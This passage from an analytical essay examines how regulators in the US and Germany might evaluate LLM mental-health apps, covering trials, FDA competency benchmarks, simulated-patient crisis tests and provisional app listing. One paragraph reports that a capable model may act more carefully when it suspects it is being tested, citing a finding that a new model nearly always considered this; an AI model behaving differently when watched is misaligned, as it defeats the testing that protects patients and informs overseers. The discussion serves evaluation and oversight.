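There are good ethical reasons for such exclusions in early trials, and a maker can list the excluded groups in the directory entry as people who should not use the app. But someone may become suicidal in the fifth week, long after a doctor checked the list. A later Dartmouth study of Therabot, listed on TrialX, is for people with cannabis use disorder and depression or anxiety, and it again excludes those at moderate or high risk of suicide. The number of trials is therefore growing without adding evidence about the people at greatest risk.

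Long follow-up matters most for detecting emotional dependence and delays in getting human care, which may take months to appear. Jacobson reported no problematic engagement in the trial and regards some attachment to Therabot as necessary, since a bond with the therapist is part of how therapy works. Kai's results give this some support, since students who felt a stronger alliance with the chatbot improved more. But Heinz told Valley News that some Therabot users were disappointed when the trial ended, and acknowledged a risk of attachment. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether a bond is useful or harmful. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 users of another tool for up to a year, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether users who got worse would have done so without the tool.

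A listed tool may run on a different model from the one tested in its trial. Therabot's developers have already stopped using Falcon and Llama 2. Jacobson expects the shared training data to keep its behaviour similar, but the 2024 trial could not test that.

### The comparison with human therapists

A defender of Therabot can fairly object that nobody holds human therapy to this standard. No one could become a psychotherapist if they first had to treat 3,000 patients without a serious event. Many trials of psychotherapy are no larger than Therabot's, and they too tend to exclude suicidal patients. No authority requires a trial of each new therapist, and a therapist may perform poorly on some days or depart from the treatment manual without anyone reading a transcript. Some patients also get worse in ordinary therapy.

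The objection is even stronger when the alternative is no treatment. Valley News cites a 2025 American Psychological Association survey in which nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients. Withholding an effective tool from people on a waiting list also harms them, but trials don't record that harm as an adverse event.

But human therapy relies on more than trials. A therapist has years of supervised practice, a licence that an authority can withdraw, and a legal duty to the patient. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years of experience who was not involved in the Therabot project, told Valley News that an app has no such responsibility. He added that an app responds only to the words a patient enters, while a therapist also reads behaviour and emotion.

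Scale makes an even bigger difference. A therapist with a dangerous habit may harm some of the few dozen patients they see in a year, and other therapists will mostly have different habits. If an LLM tool tends to misread a certain kind of suicidal message, it will do so with all its patients, and a tool with 12,000 patients will receive many such messages. If someone finds the fault, the maker can correct it for everyone at once, which no professional body can do for therapists.

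The comparison with human therapy therefore justifies listing a tool before anyone has ruled out every rare harm, but not listing it for unsupervised use based on a trial in which staff monitored every message. The case for treating a tool like a therapist would be much stronger if it were supervised and used with patients like those in its trial, since new therapists also begin under supervision.

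## Testing a tool's conduct with benchmarks and simulated patients

Trials of LLM therapy tools have mostly excluded suicidal people, so they show little about how a tool would answer one. To learn this without putting anyone at risk, a tester can write a suicidal message and read the reply. Conduct testing examines what a tool says in set situations like this one. The tester may send a single message, a prepared conversation, or the words of a simulated patient played by an actor or another AI model. An outcome trial instead measures whether the people who use the tool get better.

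Conduct tests can cover many more moments of danger than a trial can. In the earlier example, 300 trial patients hinted at suicide 60 times. Even if Seerose, the imaginary depression app, had recognised all 60 hints, it could still miss up to 5% of future ones, by the rule of three. Among 12,000 patients, who would hint about 2,400 times, it could miss up to about 120 hints. If Seerose also recognised 3,000 different simulated hints, the upper bound would fall to 0.1%, which is two or three missed hints. But this lower bound holds only if real patients hint at suicide in much the same ways as simulated ones.

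The method also detects some harms better than others. Testers can see in a transcript whether the tool missed a hint of suicidal thoughts, agreed with a delusion or encouraged avoidance. Emotional dependence and delayed care don't show up there, so testers can only look for replies that might contribute to them, such as one that discourages a patient from confiding in a relative.

### The FDA's idea of an examination for AI devices

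The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) describes how a regulator might use such tests. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could be months or years away.

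Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's view that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. The agency is considering a "competency-based" approach instead, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Examiners test a doctor on a range of skills, not on every patient the doctor might meet, and infer that the doctor will manage the rest.

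The maker would have to test the finished product, with its instructions, filters and reference material in place. A good score for the foundation model alone would not be enough because, as the law firm WSGR points out, the other layers also affect how a device performs. A product like Limbic's Unpacked, which screens messages before and after the LLM handles them, could perform much better or much worse than its foundation model alone.

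How much testing a device needs would depend on its place on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently a function acts, from giving information, through directing someone to act, to taking action under a clinician's supervision and finally taking action alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Among the FDA's examples, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high, although both functions only give information. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to the ISO 14971 risk standard, since less oversight makes harm more probable and worse consequences make it more severe.

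### Where a depression tool would fall on the grid

An unsupervised LLM tool for depression probably belongs near the highest-risk corner, since a wrong reply could at worst lead to a patient's death. Its replies include instructions as well as information, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the agency's concern that a conversation may become more directive as it continues. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a reply would not move the tool to a lower-risk position. The tool also arguably acts alone, because the conversation is the treatment and no clinician approves the replies.

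Supervision would make the tool less independent, though only slightly if the clinician doesn't read the session until the next day. A tool that only reminds patients of exercises their therapist has chosen would be lower on both axes.

The FDA has not said how much testing each part of the grid would require or, as Covington points out, how the grid relates to the existing device classes. But the agency says testing should increase with risk, so a tool in the highest-risk corner would presumably face most of the ten kinds of benchmark in the paper. The FDA uses "benchmark" to mean a reusable test with set cases and scoring. The table below lists the ten kinds, following Innolitics' account, with a possible test of Seerose for each.

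| Element | What the FDA would examine | Possible test of Seerose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising danger | Missed danger, false alarms, false reassurance, delay | A patient hints at suicide more and more clearly over 20 messages |
| Keeping to its scope | Manipulation, gradual drift, needless refusals | A patient keeps asking how to change an antidepressant dose |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence, failure to defer to a clinician | A patient asks whether they have bipolar disorder |
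| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, special groups of patients | A patient wants to stay in their room for a month |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, hasty conclusions | A patient says only that things can't go on like this |
| Handling numbers | Doses, units, implausible values | A patient reports a PHQ-9 score of 35, when the maximum is 27 |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercion, over-reliance | A patient says that nobody else understands them |
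| Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations | The same hint 100 times, then again after 200 messages |
| Performance across groups | Dialect, accent, literacy, demographics | The same hint in Bavarian dialect and in a learner's German |
| Acting through other software | Planning, failed steps, human checks | An alert to the clinic fails to send |

The last element would apply only to devices that carry out tasks in several steps. False alarms and needless refusals also count as failures. A therapy tool that sent every sad patient to a crisis line would never miss a suicidal one, but it would be useless as a treatment, and patients might learn to hide what they feel.

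According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the maker would set the scoring rules, graders and pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the foundation model. Lenz objects that the FDA does not explain how a maker should choose a pass mark, such as whether Seerose should catch 95% or 99% of suicidal hints. She thinks this explanation should come before any discussion of risk. The agency suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get. If that is a free chatbot or nothing, Seerose could pass with a much lower score.

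### From benchmarks to real patients

A device that does well on benchmarks may still do badly with patients, so the FDA would also require what it calls clinical confirmation. The paper describes five forms of confirmation, in roughly increasing order of rigour.

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which Seerose would answer messages from past therapy records.
2. Shadow deployment, in which it would draft replies during live therapy without anyone using them.
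3. Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors would talk to it.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians would judge how it handled real cases.
5. A prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment work better for software that reads X-rays than for software that talks, because a patient's next message depends on the last reply. If the patient never sees Seerose's replies, evaluators can judge each one but can't see where Seerose would have led the conversation. Actors solve this problem and can safely play suicidal patients. But they are expensive, so a maker might get a few hundred conversations from actors but would need software that plays the patient to get thousands.

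The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. An unsupervised depression tool is a poor candidate for an exemption because of its place on the grid and because the agency's advisers wanted trials with strong comparison groups. WSGR notes that the FDA would test the human and the AI as a team for some devices. That is the right choice for a supervised tool, since the patient's safety depends on both.

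Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, the checks device makers already perform to show that they built a product correctly and that it meets users' needs. She is probably right about the legal structure, but the list of elements is still useful because it gives makers of therapy tools a public account of what testing a conversation might mean.

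### How models do in simulated crises

Researchers have already run tests like these, mostly on general-purpose models. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) put questions about suicide to three chatbots. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) simulated users whose delusions grew during a conversation. *MindEval* (Pombal et al., 2025) used AI models to play patients in ordinary therapy. The most recent test, *DistressBench* (2026) from the AI data company Scale AI, covers 23 kinds of suicidal and self-harm crisis.

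| Test | Cases | Basis of the grading | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McBain and colleagues | 30 questions, each asked 100 times; 3 chatbots | 13 clinicians ranked the questions by risk | No direct answers at the highest risk, but little distinction between the middle levels |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | 16 conversations of 12 turns; 8 models | An AI grader | No safety advice at any point in 40% of conversations |
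| Pombal and colleagues | Simulated therapy patients; 12 models | An AI grader, compared with human experts | Every model averaged below 4 out of 6 |
| *DistressBench* | 718 conversations; 25 models | Criteria written by clinicians | Best model met 88.4% of weighted criteria, median model 71.4% |

A model can lose points on DistressBench for leaving out one useful step in an otherwise good answer, so these figures are not rates of dangerous replies. Reference answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, but an ordinary therapist replying without preparation might well score lower.

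More worryingly, in 35.3% of the same benchmark's conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it still missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for directing the person to help. Tests in which a model only labels messages would not detect this fault. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), for example, includes a task in which models sort messages by severity on the Columbia scale, a standard five-level measure of suicide risk. A therapy tool needs that ability, but it could label every message correctly and still not give a patient a telephone number to call for help.

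The evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. Moore, Grabb and colleagues, whose experiments included the question about tall bridges, found in 2025 that newer and larger models still gave inappropriate replies. Au Yeung and colleagues also concluded that size alone does not make a model safe. But in October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of acceptable answers from 77% to 91% in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% in conversations involving psychosis or mania.

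OpenAI wrote that test and was working to improve its model on the same problems, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere, but they are too large to dismiss. The most likely explanation for the mixed evidence is that models improve on these tasks when their developers work on them, not simply because later models are more capable. The 17-point gap between the best and the median model on DistressBench fits this explanation. The gap also means that a maker's choice of foundation model matters a good deal, though the layers around the model could narrow or widen it.

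### Does a good score predict safe conduct?

Some evidence supports the FDA's comparison with doctors. In 2007 Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues published a study of 3,424 Canadian doctors who had taken a licensing examination with actors as patients. Those who scored low on communication later received more complaints. A few staged conversations can therefore help predict conduct over years of practice, at least for humans.

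There seems to be no comparable study that links a chatbot's test scores to what later happens to its users. Test scores are also a weaker guide to later conduct for an LLM than for a doctor. A doctor who spots the danger in one patient's hint will usually spot it when another patient words it differently, whereas an LLM may fail on a small variation of a case it has just handled well. The variety of the test cases therefore matters more than their number. McBain and colleagues asked 30 questions 100 times each, which measures consistency well but covers only 30 situations.

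Test cases can also leak into a model's training data, so that the model does well because it was trained on them. The data for TrustMH-Bench's severity task date from 2019, so later models may have been trained on them. Aldo Badano, an FDA scientist, raised the related problem of overfitting at the agency's advisory meeting in 2024. The FDA could have an independent organisation keep a secret set of cases, an idea on which it asked for comments. This would work as long as the organisation replaced cases that became known, but the secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to check the quality of the cases.

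Many benchmarks score one reply at a time, but people in the Therabot trial sent an average of 260 messages each. Pombal and colleagues found that models did worse in longer conversations and with more severely ill patients, which suggests that short tests overstate how well models perform. Scripting longer conversations in advance helps only partly, because the patient's next line stays the same however bad the reply was. Simulated patients can respond to what the tool says. Bentley and colleagues (2026), who validated a test of suicide safety called VERA-MH, found that clinicians generally judged such patients realistic. However, the patients most at risk may be the hardest to imitate, because they can be terse, inconsistent or determined to hide their plans.

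In OpenAI's study, clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases. A difference of two or three points between models means little when graders disagree on about a quarter of the replies. Testers can reduce the problem by splitting one broad judgement into many small ones, as DistressBench does, or by training graders together. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, trained its clinicians this way. Kivira Health, which employs some of the study's authors, paid for the platform.

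Some disagreement among graders will remain because the clinical question is hard. Clinicians may reasonably differ on whether to stop a therapy exercise when a patient mentions passive thoughts of death. A regulator could count a reply as a failure only if nearly all graders reject it, and report disputed replies separately.

Thousands of conversations are too many for clinicians to read, so testers increasingly use an AI grader. Studies conflict on how reliable these graders are. Li and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, found that AI graders overrated models' answers and overlooked safety problems that human experts had noticed. Bentley and colleagues found that the AI grader in VERA-MH agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as individual clinicians agreed with one another. One possible reason for the difference is that VERA-MH gives its grader a detailed list of safe and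 unsafe behaviours, which leaves less to its judgement. The FDA's idea of independence would also apply to AI graders, and Innolitics proposes that humans check a sample of their decisions. The sample should include conversations that the AI grader passed, because any dangers it overlooked would be in those.

Any test of a capable model may also overstate how carefully it treats patients, because the model may behave more carefully when there are signs that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in nearly every case of one evaluation, a new model considered that it might be under test. More realistic simulated patients would help, as would comparing the test results with a sample of real conversations, if the patients had consented.

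The replies to these objections are good enough to make conduct tests worthwhile, but they justify rejecting a tool that fails more strongly than approving one that passes. If Seerose ignores one in ten simulated hints at suicide, a directory can reject it without knowing exactly how realistic the hints were. A pass would show only that Seerose avoided the faults the testers thought of. The third premise of the argument for relying on a scheme is that evidence gathered before listing reveals serious harms. Adding conduct tests to trials makes this premise more plausible, but it remains weak for dependence and delayed care.

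### What doctors and industry told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid in principle but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on it. Without these, makers might describe similar products differently, or design them to fall just short of a stricter category. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" and would rather have makers show that a device can perform particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs more help.

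The tasks on the Chamber's list overlap heavily with the FDA's ten elements, so part of this dispute is about terminology. But the Chamber has a point, because "competent" suggests that a tool will cope with situations nobody has tested, and that is the weakest step in the argument for conduct testing.

The conflict is more substantial over patients who use a device by themselves. The FDA is considering whether such devices carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer. The Chamber says that the agency should not presume this, and should look at what comes between the output and a clinical decision. Earlier, at a November 2025 meeting, the FDA's advisers were hesitant to recommend the hypothetical depression tool for higher-risk patients without clinician oversight, RAPS reported. At the same meeting, Abrams (2025), in *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*,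 warned on behalf of Public Citizen that devices that fail could drain people's "pockets, autonomy and spirit".

The Chamber's own test supports the cautious answer for an unsupervised therapy tool. The test distinguishes information that a patient will discuss at a later appointment from advice to change a medicine at once. A patient who talks to Seerose may have no later appointment, and no clinician reviews the reply before the patient acts on it.

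Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, and argued that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is in tension with the Chamber's view that a qualified human reviewer should count towards a lower risk rating. If a maker gets an easier examination because a clinician supervises its tool, the clinician will want to know who is liable when supervision fails. The providers' argument is also weakened by a conflict of interest, since a maker may be the best equipped to test its product but has the most to gain from a pass. Having the maker pay for the tests and independent graders score them would meet both concerns.

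Device companies and doctors had disagreed over how the FDA should regulate generative AI before the paper appeared. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the industry group AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new procedures.

### Conduct testing in the German scheme

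The German scheme has no obvious counterpart to the FDA's examination. Even the patient safety questionnaire in the DiGA ordinance does not require a test of what the app says to a suicidal or deluded patient.

Some testing of this kind may happen earlier, when the maker seeks the CE mark. A careful maker would include such tests in its risk management file, and a notified body could ask for them. But each maker would choose its own cases and pass marks, so BfArM could not compare tools even if it saw the results.

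Makers already have to give BfArM free access to their apps, so as a modest first step its staff, or clinicians working for it, could test every LLM app submitted for approval on the same set of simulated patients. The cases would have to be in German, because success on an English benchmark such as DistressBench doesn't show that a tool can recognise a hint in another language. BfArM might find it hard to reject an app for failing a test that the ordinance doesn't mention, but a bad result could count as a "justified reason" under section 3 to demand the maker's safety documents.

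## Provisional listing: payment before proof

Most German prescription apps enter the directory before their makers have proved that they help patients. In the meantime, any doctor can prescribe them and insurers pay for them. The fourth premise of the argument for relying on a scheme is that this early exposure is acceptably small and short. German law limits how long the exposure may last, but not how many patients may use the app.

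### How the German procedure works

Provisional listing is open only to devices in classes I and IIa. The maker of a class IIb device must prove a positive care effect before the device enters the directory, according to the yearly report to parliament by the insurers' national association (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026). This should exclude an LLM tool that treats depression by itself from provisional listing, since it belongs in class IIb at least. So suppose the maker of Seerose, the imaginary depression app, has rebuilt it on an LLM but leaves a therapist in charge of treatment, which puts it in class IIa.

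The maker submits a plan for the main trial, drawn up by an independent institute, and early data that make a benefit plausible. *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track* (Goeldner and Gehder, 2024) describes these data as a preliminary study of the app's basic features. If BfArM accepts the application, Seerose enters the directory and the maker has 12 months to finish the trial. BfArM can extend this by up to 12 months if the results so far make success likely.

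The maker sets the price for the first 12 months. A negotiated price applies from month 13, but the insurers' association can't start negotiating until the trial phase ends, so insurers keep paying the maker's price and claim back the difference later. Suppose Seerose costs €544 for 90 days, its trial phase lasts 20 months, and the negotiated price is €227 (both prices are the current averages). The maker then repays €317 for each prescription from months 13 to 20 and keeps everything it earned in the first year.

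If the maker can't prove a benefit, BfArM removes Seerose from the directory. The price from month 13 is then usually set to zero, so the maker must repay insurers everything they have paid from that month on. It keeps the first year's income. It can apply again after a year with new evidence, but not for a second provisional listing. Removal doesn't affect the CE mark, so the maker can keep selling Seerose to people who pay for it themselves.

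The pricing rules favour AI products in one respect. A provisional app with more than 2,000 users in its first year normally has to be priced at least 20% below a ceiling for its field of medicine, and one with more than 10,000 users at least 40% below. The ceiling for mental illness was €599.40 in the summer of 2026. Apps whose main function is based on AI are exempt, so Seerose's maker could exceed either user threshold without having to lower its price.

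### How provisional apps have fared

Goeldner and Gehder counted the apps in the directory in the summer of 2024, and GKV-Spitzenverband counted them again 18 months later.

| | 1 July 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apps ever listed | 64 | 74 |
| Permanently listed | 35 | 48 |
| Of these, first listed provisionally | 24 | 34 |
| Still provisional | 21 | 10 |
| Removed | 8 | 16 |

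All 16 removed apps had been listed provisionally. The insurers say each was removed because its maker could not prove a benefit. This may cover both trials that found no effect and trials that the maker never finished. Meskendahl and Bachmann, writing for the manufacturers, suspect that growing regulatory demands are also driving some companies out. Nine makers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025.

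Mental health apps have done better than the rest. According to the lists in the two reports, 21 provisional apps that BfArM files at least partly under mental health had received a decision by then, and 18 had become permanent. In other fields, 16 of 29 had become permanent. The three mental health apps that failed were a course for panic disorder, a course for chronic pain and an app called MindDoc.

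Provisional listing usually lasts longer than the 12-month limit. Of the 34 apps that became permanently listed, only four did so within 12 months, and half took 24 months or longer. The average for all completed cases is 20 months. Part of the delay comes from BfArM, because the period includes the time it needs to assess the results.

Several apps stayed provisional beyond the 24-month limit. Levidex took 29 months and Novego's anxiety course took 25. The longest case by far was the migraine app sinCephalea, which entered the directory in October 2022 at €690 per prescription. BfArM removed it two years later for lack of a proven benefit, but a court ordered the agency to put it back while the maker's lawsuit continued. The company went into insolvency proceedings in February 2025. A higher court's decision led to the app's final removal on 22 January 2026, more than three years after insurers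 started paying for it. Over €10 million of what they paid may now be unrecoverable.

An app can win permanent listing without being shown to work for everyone who received it. About one in five of the 34 apps lost part of their original scope when their listing became permanent. Selfapy's depression course, for example, kept only two of its nine diagnoses. Patients with the other seven had used it for more than a year, but the maker could not show that it helped them.

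### The argument over abolishing it

Meskendahl and Bachmann call the provisional phase important to the scheme's success and note that 34 of the 50 apps that completed it became permanent. The insurers' report counts the same 34 out of all 60 that started, which makes the record look worse. The makers' figure is fairer, because the ten unfinished apps might or might not have become permanent. Adding sinCephalea makes it 34 of 51, or two in three.

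A third of the apps fail, and the trials that the others passed were mostly at high risk of bias, so it is hard to accept the makers' further claim that the preliminary studies are a very robust indicator of a later benefit. A better argument for the provisional phase is that it helps small companies to pay for a trial. Only 14 apps have gone straight to a permanent listing. However, two of the six new apps in 2025 did so, which suggests that the provisional phase isn't essential.

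The insurers want to abolish provisional listing and have negotiated prices apply from the first day. They estimate that they have advanced €119 million to makers since 2020. The makers may keep €56 million of this, the amount by which first-year prices exceeded the prices negotiated later. They should repay the other €63 million, if they are still solvent. First-year spending on apps that BfArM later removed was only €7.5 million, about 2% of the roughly €400 million that insurers have spent on DiGA. Most of the money at issue therefore went to apps that eventually proved a benefit, at prices the insurers consider too high.

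Germany's 2026 digital health bill, GeDIG, would be an obvious place to decide whether to keep provisional listing. Provisional listing was still in force at the end of August, when the AOK insurers published a position paper asking lawmakers to end it. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ruf nach neuen Regeln für Finanzierung digitaler Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) reports that the AOK also wants the apps to meet the same standard of proof as other treatments statutory insurers cover.

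These arguments are about money and benefit and hardly touch on patient safety, but the insurers' report also describes two practices that matter for safety. Some makers advertise provisional apps as clinically proven, and German law lets them advertise to the public, which it forbids for prescription medicines. Some also work with telemedicine platforms, where a patient fills in a short questionnaire and has a video call with whichever doctor is free. That doctor certifies the diagnosis, the insurer approves the app, and the patient's regular doctor may know nothing about it.

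### Ten thousand users and a trial arm of 150

Suppose 10,000 people use Seerose during its first provisional year, and it fails seriously for 1 in 1,000 of them, for example by answering a suicidal message in a way that makes an attempt more likely. We would expect ten such failures. Meanwhile, 150 people use Seerose in the maker's trial. The chance that at least one of them experiences a serious failure is 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14%, so the trial will most likely end without one.

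Ten thousand is high for a first year, but a popular app could reach it. Goeldner and Gehder found that zanadio, a weight-loss app, averaged 77 prescriptions a day over its first three years, or about 28,000 a year, and it was provisionally listed for 22 months of that time. Most apps that fail are much less popular. The 16 removed apps had a median of about 700 prescriptions in their first year, and about 19,000 in total, estimated by dividing insurers' spending on each app by its price. Exposure to unproven apps has therefore often been small, but only because demand for them was low.

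If BfArM made everyone wait for the trial, any benefit would depend on how common the failure is.

| Rate of serious failure | Chance that a trial arm of 150 sees at least one | Expected failures among 10,000 provisional users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 200 |
| 1 in 200 | 53% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 10 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 3% | 2 |

Abolishing provisional listing would protect patients from common failures but only postpone rare ones. If Seerose fails one user in 50, the trial will almost certainly reveal it, and waiting for the result would spare about 200 people. If it fails one in 1,000, the trial will probably miss the problem, Seerose will be permanently listed, and the ten failures will happen a year or two later.

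Waiting can also harm patients. Meskendahl and Bachmann put the average wait for psychotherapy in Germany at 20 weeks. In Seerose's imaginary trial, ten more people in every 100 improved with the app than without it, which would mean 1,000 more among 10,000. A regulator could reasonably accept ten serious failures in return for that benefit, particularly if some could be caught in time. But during the provisional phase, nobody knows whether Seerose will be shown to have a benefit.

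A time limit controls the number of failures only if the number of users per month stays low. The same 10,000 users could arrive in three months or in 24. At a steady pace, an average provisional phase of 20 months would bring Seerose almost 17,000 users and 17 failures. The fourth premise is therefore false as a description of the rules. It has often been true in practice, but it is least likely to hold for a tool that people enjoy talking to.

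### Early access in France, Belgium and Britain

Other European countries also pay for some apps early, though Goeldner and Gehder noted in 2024 that France and Belgium had not reached the German scale. France's scheme, PECAN (*prise en charge anticipée numérique*), lasts one year and the maker cannot renew it. The state also fixes the payment, which in 2024 was €435 for a patient's first three months with a therapeutic app and a much smaller monthly sum after that. These rules would meet most of the German insurers' objections, but they don't limit the number of patients.

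Belgium can temporarily reimburse an app as part of a defined course of care while the maker gathers evidence. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, carries out early value assessments of promising technologies with limited evidence. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety. They come with support from a trained practitioner, who also monitors the patient's risk, and local health services don't have to buy them.

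The Belgian and British arrangements suit an LLM tool better than the German one does, because they make it more likely that a professional knows the patient is using it. They also reach fewer people, which is a disadvantage if the tool is good.

### TEMPO: early access without authorisation

The American pilot, TEMPO, goes further than any of these schemes because its products don't need the usual authorisation before sale, whereas a DiGA has its CE mark before patients receive it. According to the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a maker can also ask for relief from the rules on studies of unauthorised devices, including informed consent and review by an ethics board. The FDA decides case by case, so some makers may get less relief.

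The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) describes it as a ten-year programme that pays digital health companies for patients' outcomes instead of for services. Medicare makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition, publishes results adjusted for how ill the patients were, and can exclude organisations that fall short on quality, safety or outcomes.

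The conditions for entry are stricter than Germany's in some ways. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists them:

- The maker must be based in the United States.
- The product must be a medical device intended to improve outcomes in one of four fields, one of which is depression and anxiety.
- It must accompany outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.
- It must not present a potential for serious risk to patients.

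AI devices are eligible, and the conditions don't exclude generative ones. But the FDA's hypothetical tool, which a patient uses at home in place of ordinary therapy, would probably fail the third condition and perhaps the fourth.

In return, makers collect data on how their patients fare and share them with the FDA. The agency suggests that an applicant propose performance goals, a statistical plan, a date for seeking full authorisation, and interim reports on adverse events and new risks, for example every six months. Unlike the German rules, the FDA scheme doesn't require a comparison group, so it may be hard to tell whether patients improved because of the device. But its data come from the patients who receive the device, whereas a German maker can run its trial with a few hundred volunteers while thousands of other people use the app on prescription.

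The FDA plans to admit up to about ten makers in each field. It announced the first, the glucose monitoring company Dexcom, on 22 July (FDA, 2026). By 21 August it had added Cadence, which makes a tool for managing high blood pressure, and two mental health companies, SonderMind and Limbic. SonderMind's app is for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. People with suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder should not use it, according to MedTech Dive.

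Limbic's Unpacked shows that a generative mental health tool can qualify. It excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that the company submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

Innolitics describes the most relevant published study. In it, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an LLM, or an LLM inside Limbic's system of checks. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the transcripts on a scale for competence in CBT. Limbic's system averaged 4.5, higher than both the LLM alone (3.2) and the human therapists. This is good evidence that Unpacked can conduct a competent session. The study didn't measure whether anyone recovered, and its volunteers had reported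 no risk of harming themselves, so it provides little evidence about rare failures.

TEMPO limits the number of makers but not the number of patients. Fierce Healthcare puts the potential audience for Unpacked at 34 million Medicare beneficiaries, although only those with depression or anxiety who join ACCESS can use it. The pilot also has no equivalent of Germany's 12-month period, since the FDA discusses with each maker when it should apply for authorisation. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that Medicare is extending the payment model to more conditions, including substance use disorder.

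Much therefore depends on the supervising clinicians, whom Limbic employs itself. The FDA's notice doesn't say how many patients one clinician may supervise. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that ACCESS pays fairly little, which rewards companies for treating more patients with the same staff. Limbic has a financial reason to give each clinician more patients, but it must also keep patients' results good enough to be paid.

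### Capping users and requiring a clinician

Germany could limit exposure by capping the number of patients during the provisional phase. This would be easy to administer, because insurers issue a code for every prescription and the pricing rules already depend on whether an app has passed 2,000 or 10,000 users. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, we would expect two failures among 2,000 patients, compared with ten among 10,000. At the average price, 2,000 prescriptions would also bring in about €1.1 million, roughly the cost of a trial.

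A cap would work best if someone monitored those 2,000 patients closely. At the same failure rate, there is an 86% chance that at least one would experience a serious failure, compared with 14% in the trial arm. BfArM could then stop new prescriptions until the maker had found the cause. If reviewers found no failure, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.15%, and BfArM could admit another 2,000 patients, expecting no more than about three failures among them on average. Patient number 2,001 may be just as ill as the others and would have to wait. That is a real drawback, though people who want to join a drug trial face the same problem when it is full.

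Mandatory supervision by a clinician would reduce the harm per patient, making a cap less urgent but still necessary. A therapist who reads the sessions can notice that Seerose missed a hint of suicidal thoughts, or that it has spent three weeks agreeing with a patient's reasons for staying at home. But if the therapist reads a session the next day, the patient has already received Seerose's reply.

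Supervising each patient for ten minutes a week over 12 weeks would take two hours and would also cost €140, at an assumed €70 an hour. That is about a quarter of the average price in the first year but more than 60% of the average negotiated price. Seerose's maker could afford the therapist during the provisional listing but might be tempted to drop the supervision once the price fell, even though the trial had tested the supervised version.

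An LLM tool that treats depression also needs supervision to qualify for a provisional listing, because an unsupervised tool belongs in a class that has to prove its benefit first. But a maker could state in Seerose's intended purpose that it is used under supervision, then supply it to patients whose only contact with a doctor was one video call. Insurers could prevent this by releasing the code only after a named therapist has agreed to supervise the patient.

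## Evidence collected after listing

A trial of the size usual in Germany will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. A listed app with 12,000 patients a year would harm about one patient a month in this way. The fifth premise of the argument for relying on a scheme is that someone notices such harms in time to correct or withdraw the tool.

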